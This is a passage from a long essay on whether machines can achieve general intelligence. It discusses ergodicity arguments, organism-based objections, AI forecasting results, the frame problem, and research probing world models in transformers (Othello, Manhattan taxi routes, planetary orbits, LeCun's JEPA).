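The left side is the average along a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Rolling dice is ergodic. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each.

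Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. If four people start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two tosses, they end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, as expected, but three of the four have lost money.

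A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52p. A tiny number of extremely lucky histories account for the difference.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning as follows. Training looks for a function f that has a low average error on n examples:

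R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far f(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. Developers want a low expected error on the cases the system will meet in use, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. The average error on the training data is a reliable guide to R(f) only if the training cases and the cases met in use come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases met in use will always include some that the training distribution lacks. If so, a system could do very well on past data and still fail in use.

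But a process can be non-ergodic and easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, and someone draws one and tosses it forever. The share of heads will be 0 or 1, never the one-half average across possible draws, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who has seen one toss can predict all the rest. The gamble is learnable too, because its odds never change. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is regular in a way that real complex systems are not. They still need evidence, beyond the definition of ergodicity, that brains and societies have too few recurring patterns to learn from.

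When the cases do change, the learner loses its guarantee, but it does not necessarily fail. In the 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith went further. They considered mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT appeared later that year. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) says that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, although he denies that it understands what it is "saying".

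### The coping and emulation arguments

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, restates the book's case as two arguments. Both use the idea of an "adequate and synoptic" model, meaning one that is accurate enough for its purpose and complete enough for someone to engineer or emulate the system with it. In slightly simplified words, with "full model" for Simon's phrase, the coping argument is:

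- (1) Some complex systems have no full computational model.
- (2) We cope.
- (3) If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we have full models of some of these systems, namely ones in our surroundings.
- (4) So our brains are not computers.

The emulation argument also starts from (1) and continues:

- (5) Our brains are complex systems of this kind.
- (6) If our brains have no full model, nobody can emulate them on a computer closely enough for whole-brain emulation.
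- (7) If nobody can emulate them that closely, they are not computers.
- (8) So our brains are not computers.

Simon accepts (1) and (5) for the sake of argument and attacks the rest. He thinks "cope" has two meanings in the coping argument. If it means doing as well as someone with full models of the weather, markets and other people, then (2) is false. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men.

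If "cope" only means muddling through as people do, (3) is false, because rough models and rules of thumb are often enough, and computers can run those. NASA has brought back samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away, even though astronomers have no general formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another. Simon also points out that being complex and chaotic doesn't in itself help a system survive, since a hurricane is both and doesn't last long. An organism has to control what happens inside it, and he finds it hard to think of a better way to do that than computation.

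His reply to the emulation argument distinguishes a kind of thing from a particular example of it. Forecasters can't say which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, a program might have human-level intelligence without being able to predict every choice Simon will make. The SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s, could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but musicians still made music with it. Anyone who denied that it was music would have to explain why the missing timing was essential.

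This seems right, and it also applies to artificial networks. Nobody could predict every output of a large network without knowing its exact weights, because small differences in the weights can lead to large differences in behaviour later. Yet the network is certainly a computer program. Simon's replies show that someone can accept that brains are chaotic and unpredictable and still hold the computational theory. They do not show that the brain is a computer, and he doesn't say that they do.

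### Would a machine have to copy the brain?

Simon's two arguments end with a conclusion about brains. Landgrebe and Smith need another premise to reach a conclusion about machines, namely that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport, a computer scientist, rejects this premise. He thinks that the aim of AI is to find out how much of thinking is computable, and that a machine could use other means to do what people do. People also differ, so a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

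Rapaport also distinguishes what is impossible from what nobody yet knows how to do. Landgrebe and Smith compare general intelligence in machines to a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. But most of their evidence is that no *existing* mathematics can model complex systems, which shows only that nobody yet knows how to model them. To prove that a program is impossible, one would normally assume that it exists and derive a contradiction, as mathematicians do for a program that could tell whether any other program will stop. Their book contains no such proof. To support the claim that new mathematics won't help, it cites the opinions of two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

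Even if a full model is impossible, a machine may not need one. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have nothing like it, and what matters is how many serious accidents happen. Rapaport adds that leaving things out is often what makes a model useful. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would never get anything done. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. (He also doubted in 2023 that deep learning was a long enough ladder by itself, and expected a combination with symbolic programs to do better.)

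Others appeal directly to physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* gives three answers to this. First, Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. Second, a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can obtain these. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they do not claim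 that the simulation would miss a non-physical part of the mind.

The answer about the starting state gives a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but Aaronson didn't expect that either when he imagined simulating Einstein. The answer about a single history is much weaker. A person's brain also follows only one history, and a person can't predict an open environment either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding suitably to new situations without preparation. If Einstein's brain could do that, an exact simulation could too.

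### Goals and new uses for things

Landgrebe and Smith hold that inanimate nature also consists of complex systems, so their argument doesn't explain what a mind has that a thunderstorm lacks. A group of biologists and philosophers around Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman start with that difference and trace it to the way living things make themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a single cell. The cell's chemistry produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right internal conditions, which the membrane maintains by controlling what enters and leaves. The cell builds the membrane from its own proteins and fats. Each part of the process depends on the others, and the cell has to keep the whole process going. Biologists call this self-making organisation autopoiesis.

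Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build an argument against general intelligence in machines on this basis:

1. An organism has to act to stay alive, so it has goals of its own. Even a bacterium swims towards food. This does not require consciousness.
2. Goals turn the things around it into opportunities and obstacles, which psychologists call affordances.
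3. Goals and circumstances keep changing, so nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have.
4. An algorithm can only combine objects and properties that someone has defined for it, explicitly or implicitly.
5. So an algorithm can't discover genuinely new uses, which general intelligence requires.

Their main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, serve as a tractor chassis, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on a corner. None of these uses follows logically from the others. A planning program could work out the last use only if it already had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, plus a rule that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them.

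Someone who can't list all the uses of an engine block in advance may still be able to define a space that contains them. A programmer could define the finite set of all strings of up to 600 letters and spaces in one line of code. That set includes a description of every use for an engine block that anyone will ever describe that briefly in English. The difficulty is finding the useful strings among an astronomical number of useless ones.

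Roli and colleagues do address this difficulty. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, it may discover that the block has sharp corners, but nothing indicates that the corners matter more than the fact that the block can slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until it has completed them all. Learning by reward has the same problem. But a network first trained on text does not have to start with random moves, and neither does a person who has seen someone crack a nut with a stone.

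Roli and colleagues answer that deep learning still works within limits set from outside, because its designers choose the data and the measure of success. By that standard, people's ideas have outside sources too, in evolution and upbringing. Roli and colleagues would say that people, unlike networks, have goals of their own and so can look at a problem in a new way. They also say that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, with no contribution from its own history. In the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a reader replies that a trained network does have such a history, stored in its weights.

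Roli and colleagues also use the example of Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They conclude that mathematical insights like his are not algorithmic. The AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture is evidence against this conclusion, and also against Penrose's view.

### Competence without a life to protect

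Jaeger takes general intelligence to include the ability to set and adjust one's own goals. On that definition, a machine that could do every task anyone gave it, including new ones, but couldn't set its own goals would not be generally intelligent. If general intelligence instead means competence across the range of tasks people can do, the machine would qualify, just as an accountant is no less competent because her employer decides what she works on.

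Jaeger concedes that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks, and Roli and colleagues think that AI systems could have "quite impressive and general abilities". They also discuss the objection that no experiment might be able to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument may not matter in practice. They reply that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms repair themselves. That gives biologists a reason to take the account seriously, but it does not imply that the imitation would perform badly.

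So the argument from self-making is mostly about whether machines can be agents the way living things are. Today's language models do not make or repair their own hardware, and Jaeger is right that adding more weights won't change that. He thinks programs can imitate self-making, and that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

One part of the argument does predict that machines will perform worse. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) distinguish small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world because its rules define every problem that can arise. Most of life takes place in a large world, where clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and an organism must work out what is relevant before it can reason about it. They argue that only something that can be harmed, and ultimately die, has any basis for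 telling what is relevant. If so, machines should do badly wherever nobody has picked out the relevant facts beforehand.

### Forecasting the news

Forecasting world events is a good test of this and of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Elections, wars and markets are open systems, and almost anything in the news might be relevant to them. Landgrebe and Smith, who distrust existing benchmarks, predict that machines will fail on tests whose data are new, constantly renewed and absent from training. Questions about the future meet these conditions because their answers don't exist when forecasters make their predictions. Typical examples are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

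In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. In the summer 2025 contest, a bot that combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news service came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

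Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
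| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The best professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot. Most bots are much worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The professionals were 20 points ahead of the bots in the spring of 2025, which shows that the contest measures skill. If world events were completely unpredictable, both teams would have been guessing and would have tied then too. The bots later almost closed the gap. The future is still hard for both to predict, as Simon's reply about human coping would suggest.

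This result is surprising on Landgrebe and Smith's account of training, but less so if a system can learn a method that remains useful when the facts change. A forecasting bot can read today's news as input, so it does not need to have seen today's situation in training as long as it has learned how to weigh such evidence, for example by checking how often similar things have happened before. Some patterns in human affairs evidently last long enough for that to work.

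Other forecasting results are harder to interpret. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) compared AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown exceptional accuracy over many questions. But ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, found that no human or machine had reliably beaten that price. A program that copied the price would have done as well as the best forecasters, so parity on those questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

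The evidence also covers only a narrow range of non-physical tasks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

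In these contests people also write the questions and decide what counts as an answer. The bots have to find the relevant evidence, which is part of what Jaeger and colleagues say algorithms can't do, but they don't have to decide what is worth predicting. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), Jaeger discussed the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. A contest could test that too if people and machines proposed the questions, which were then scored a year later on whether they had turned out to matter.

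## Does intelligence need internal models of the world, and do networks have them?

Jaeger and colleagues complain that algorithms cannot determine what is relevant, which is a version of a much older complaint. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted programs to reason in logic, noticed that such programs have trouble with the things an action leaves unchanged, which people hardly think about. They called this difficulty the frame problem.

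Suppose a household robot carries a tray of cups from the kitchen to the living room. Its program stores facts about the house as sentences, along with rules for how actions change them. One rule is that carrying a thing to a room puts it in that room, so the robot can conclude that the tray is now in the living room. It cannot conclude that the fridge is still in the kitchen or that the curtains are still blue, because no rule covers what carrying a tray does to fridges and curtains. Programmers could add those rules, but with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact they would need nearly 100,000 of them, almost all specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

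The obvious remedy, assuming that every fact stays true unless a rule changes it, keeps the fridge in place but also leaves the cups in mid-air in the kitchen. Logicians eventually found ways to handle such side effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* considers the technical problem more or less solved.

Philosophers took up the wider problem of how a thinker finds the few facts that matter without first going through all the others. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has this fact in memory but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot, designed to work out all the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't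 change the colour of the walls, and has started another proof about the wheels, when the bomb goes off. A third robot sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off while it is still adding to the list of things to ignore.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million facts about everyday objects to be enough for common sense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that the difficulty was picking out the facts that bear on the current situation, not storing them. If a program uses rules for that, each rule applies only in some situations, so the program needs more rules for when to use the first ones, and so on without end. People avoid the regress, he thought, because they are already in the middle of doing something, and what matters for it stands out without their having to start from a neutral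 list of facts.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption, common to AI and cognitive science, that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus's evidence came largely from how people acquire skills. He and his brother Stuart used the example of learning to drive. An instructor tells a beginner to change gear at a certain speed. With practice, the learner takes in the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and an experienced driver just changes gear. The brothers thought that experts had stopped using rules altogether, rather than learning to follow the beginner's rules quickly and unconsciously, so they expected that a program built from the rules experts recite when asked would never get much beyond competence.

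The Dreyfus brothers recognised that this argument does not obviously apply to neural networks. In 1988 they welcomed networks as a way to get skilful behaviour from examples, with no theory of the task, but they had doubts about how networks would generalise. Hubert Dreyfus liked to tell of a network that the army had trained to spot tanks among trees. It worked on the original photographs but failed on new ones, because the pictures with tanks had been taken in different light from those without. The story is probably a legend, but a network may indeed find a pattern that fits the examples and means nothing to us. The brothers argued that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share our sense of what matters, and therefore our needs and desires and something like our bodies. Hubert later debated the need for a body with the sociologist Harry Collins.

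Hubert Dreyfus's record as a forecaster is mixed. He was right that hand-written facts would not give computers common sense. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected millions of such facts over several decades and did not produce it. He was too pessimistic about computer chess, because he thought expert play depended on a human ability to zero in on the promising part of the board. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second.

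In 1972 Dreyfus listed understanding ordinary language in context among the things that nobody could program. Language models weren't programmed to do this in his sense, because they learn from examples. But they now handle ordinary language well without needs or bodies, which is hard to reconcile with what the Dreyfus brothers thought networks would require.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks, the roboticist who later answered Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", tried in the 1980s to do without stored facts. He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. The bottom layer of one early robot, Allen, steered it away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander, changing its heading about every ten seconds. A third made it look for distant places and head for them. All the layers ran at once, and the higher ones could override signals in the lower ones. Allen had no map or central planner.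 A later robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and collected empty drink cans.

Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored description goes out of date, whereas a robot that keeps looking always has current information. It does not have to infer that the fridge is still in the kitchen, so it avoids much of the frame problem. Simple reactions can also combine to produce more complex behaviour. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, recalls the roboticist Maja Mataric saying "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing" as she showed a film of her robots moving through the laboratory together.

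Looking at the world is less useful when the information a machine needs is somewhere else or in the future. The Roomba, the vacuum cleaner from the company Brooks co-founded, illustrates this. The first models, from 2002, had no map and bounced around a room until they had probably covered it. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map, so the machine could clean in rows, leave to recharge and return to where it had stopped. The map helps because the view from the charging dock doesn't show which rooms are still dirty.

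The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin question more generally whether internal states have content at all. A tree gains rings as it ages, but the rings are not a belief about its age and cannot be mistaken. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has explained how states in a nervous system that vary with the surroundings become accurate or mistaken about them. They conclude that perception and basic skills involve no content, and that people acquire it only with language and other shared practices.

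One reply, associated with the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that a state can represent something if their structures match and the system makes use of that match. It is a separate question whether this is enough for the state to refer to anything. Hutto and Myin's doubt matters less for forecasting what machines can do than it seems to, because they can agree that a robot contains something structured like a street plan, and would get lost without it, and still deny that the plan is true or false.

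### What a general agent has to know

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined. *MetaOthello* (2026) separates two common meanings. In research on how networks work internally, a world model is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the current state, such as the positions of the pieces in a game. In reinforcement learning, it is a model that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action.

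In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the predictive meaning of "model" and prove nearly the opposite of Brooks's slogan: any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and an outsider can recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

Their environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent's chance of achieving each goal up to a given depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

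The proof works by offering the agent bets. Take a robot at a stiff door that opens with some unknown probability p each time the robot pushes it:

1. Give the robot a choice of two goals. Over 100 pushes, the door must open at most k times, or else more than k times. The robot commits itself with its first action, say by switching a light on or off.
2. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If p is 0.7, it chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large.
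3. Raise k until the choice flips, which happens at about 70. The estimate of p is then 70/100.
4. Do the same for every state and action. The result is a full table of what each action does.

Real agents make mistakes, so the flip may come a little early or late. For an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

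With p = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001 it is at most 0.007. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved with depth as the formula suggests.

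The theorem assumes that the agent can see everything at every moment, which is all that Brooks's slogan requires. The agent still needs a model, because looking shows where things are now, not what a push will do. Allen and Herbert are not counterexamples, since they pursued very few goals. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the environment from the choices of even a perfect agent of that kind.

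Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original theorem's assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and for agents that see only part of their environment. The agent also needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

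The theorem shows that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it. The goals in the proof are in effect bets on how often an action works, so it is unsurprising that the odds can be recovered from the choices of an agent that bets well. The theorem also assumes a finite set of states with fixed probabilities, which the real world does not have. Landgrebe and Smith could accept the theorem and use it to argue that if nobody can model an open world, no agent can be general in it. Richens and colleagues partly agree, writing that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. But people face the same restriction, and they are the standard against which general intelligence is judged.

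### The Othello board

The theorem doesn't show that any existing network is a general enough agent, and a network trained only to continue sequences may not be an agent at all. To find out what such networks contain, researchers have to examine their internals. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of the player's own.

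Researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The training data did not include the rules, the colours of the discs or any indication that there was a board. On new games, the move the model ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Another version was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well on games that began with that move, which shows that the model had not just memorised games.

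Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a much smaller network, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe misidentified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent on a network with random weights.

A probe could find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed, say, a black disc on a square that held a white one, and then checked which moves the network predicted. They counted an error for each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed, judging by the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged. The intervention worked just as well in another 1,000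 cases where no legal game could reach the altered board, with an average of 0.06 errors against 2.59.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that simple linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, had done badly, and that a more powerful probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues settled this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by showing that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is a sensible way for the network to keep track, since it plays both sides in turn, but earlier researchers had not thought of it.

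According to *MetaOthello*, other groups have since found the same thing in other kinds of network, and similar representations in networks trained on chess. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found the network's model of the board to be fragmented. People have also drawn large conclusions from this small game. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, took the result as support for the view that language models build world models and to some extent understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation and uses it to predict moves, but argues that this does not show that it can go on forming and keeping new ones.

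### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues suspected that making legal moves was too easy a test. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picked columns at random, without using any information about the board, would still make legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

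"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, reduced to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". Some networks were trained on the shortest routes, and the best one was trained on 91 million random routes. All of them proposed legal turns almost 100 per cent of the time, and those trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest way between pairs of points that weren't in their training data.

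Two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination should allow the same continuations. The best network failed this test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, the map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they forced a random detour at one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random routes coped much better with detours, but its share still fell to 51 per cent when, at three turns in four, the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it rated least likely. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

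Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on wanderings and found a good map. They could read off the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also found a sort of compass, a pattern of activity that points towards the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

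To check that the network used its map, they "teleported" the taxi. They picked two corners, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached one corner, they replaced the network's internal pattern for that corner with its pattern for the other. The network then made the move that was right for the other corner 93 per cent of the time. It never made that move without the replacement, and made it 8 per cent of the time when the replacement pattern came from a random corner.

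The strange flyovers arose mostly because the network lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in far fewer dimensions, and the pattern for the true position is usually strong enough to outweigh the others. On rides that were already long and still far from their goal, that pattern weakened and the network could mistake one intersection for another. Such rides made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

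The findings of Beckmann and colleagues revise the 2024 conclusion for one network and confirm it for others. In the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, they could reliably read off the position at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had seen the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them. Examples of good play may be a poor way to learn the rules because they cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

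The training method also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Jayden Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map implied by its routes was visibly closer to Manhattan's real street layout.

### Kepler or Newton

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also arrive at Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly.

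They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples, but this one did badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

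*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after 20 billion training tokens, it had learned this only roughly. The network needed a reasonably accurate measure of distance to compute gravitational force, which is proportional to 1/r².

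Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet at a time, and fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added a little noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could see:

| Past positions visible | Fit to the forces (Newton) | Fit to the shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
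| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A fit of 1 would mean a linear probe can read the quantity off perfectly. The network fits an ellipse and continues the curve when it sees a long stretch of the planet's past positions. If it sees only two positions, which are enough to give the planet's location and speed, it computes the force.

The network that saw more positions therefore does have a model, Kepler's, which is correct as far as it goes. This network predicted better over long stretches than the one with Newton's model. Liu and colleagues speculate that only Newton's kind of model would carry over to very unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They limited the other network to two positions because they knew Newton's laws need no more than that, so it did not discover gravity independently.

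### LeCun's complaint

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, thinks intelligence needs a world model and that language models have too little of one. In a 2022 interview he gave an example similar to the robot's tray. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said no text explains this, so no language model would learn it, however large. He was wrong about that example, because ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year.

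The general complaint is stronger than the example. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and much of it is too obvious for anyone to write down. Some of these models' errors do look like the result of learning only from text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate, but often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. Later research found that stating what people can see through a transparent bag removed many of these errors.

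LeCun also argues that errors must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, this is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and practically zero for 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are irretrievable fails for a model that can notice a mistake and go back. The long proofs that models now produce show that the formula can greatly underestimate how often long answers are right.

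His alternative is still deep learning. It learns mainly from video, and it predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. A second, the predictor, tries to guess the numbers that the encoder would give for a hidden part. Training reduces the difference

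‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖,

where x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E the encoder and P the predictor. E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The copy helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives the same numbers for everything, which would make prediction perfect.

The best-known system of this kind is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. The group trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how an arm's movements change the scene. Given a picture of the desired result, the system predicts the effects of many possible movements, makes the one predicted to bring the scene closest to the picture, and then observes the scene again. It therefore combines a world model, in the predictive sense, with Brooks's practice of checking the world itself. In laboratories that were not in its training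 data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, taking about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

An earlier version scored 98 per cent on a test of whether it registers impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. But on a harder test that Meta published in 2025, the leading video systems did little better than chance, while people found it easy. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, based on these ideas. So far the approach has produced useful physical predictions over short periods, but nothing close to a language model's range of abilities.

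Language models may also be able to acquire what he says they lack. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) agrees that world modelling is a missing piece and cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as a reason to add it. It trains a language model to predict how the digital environments in which AI agents work will respond to the agents' actions, and reports that this model achieves better results than existing frontier models.

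### Learned states and hand-written symbols

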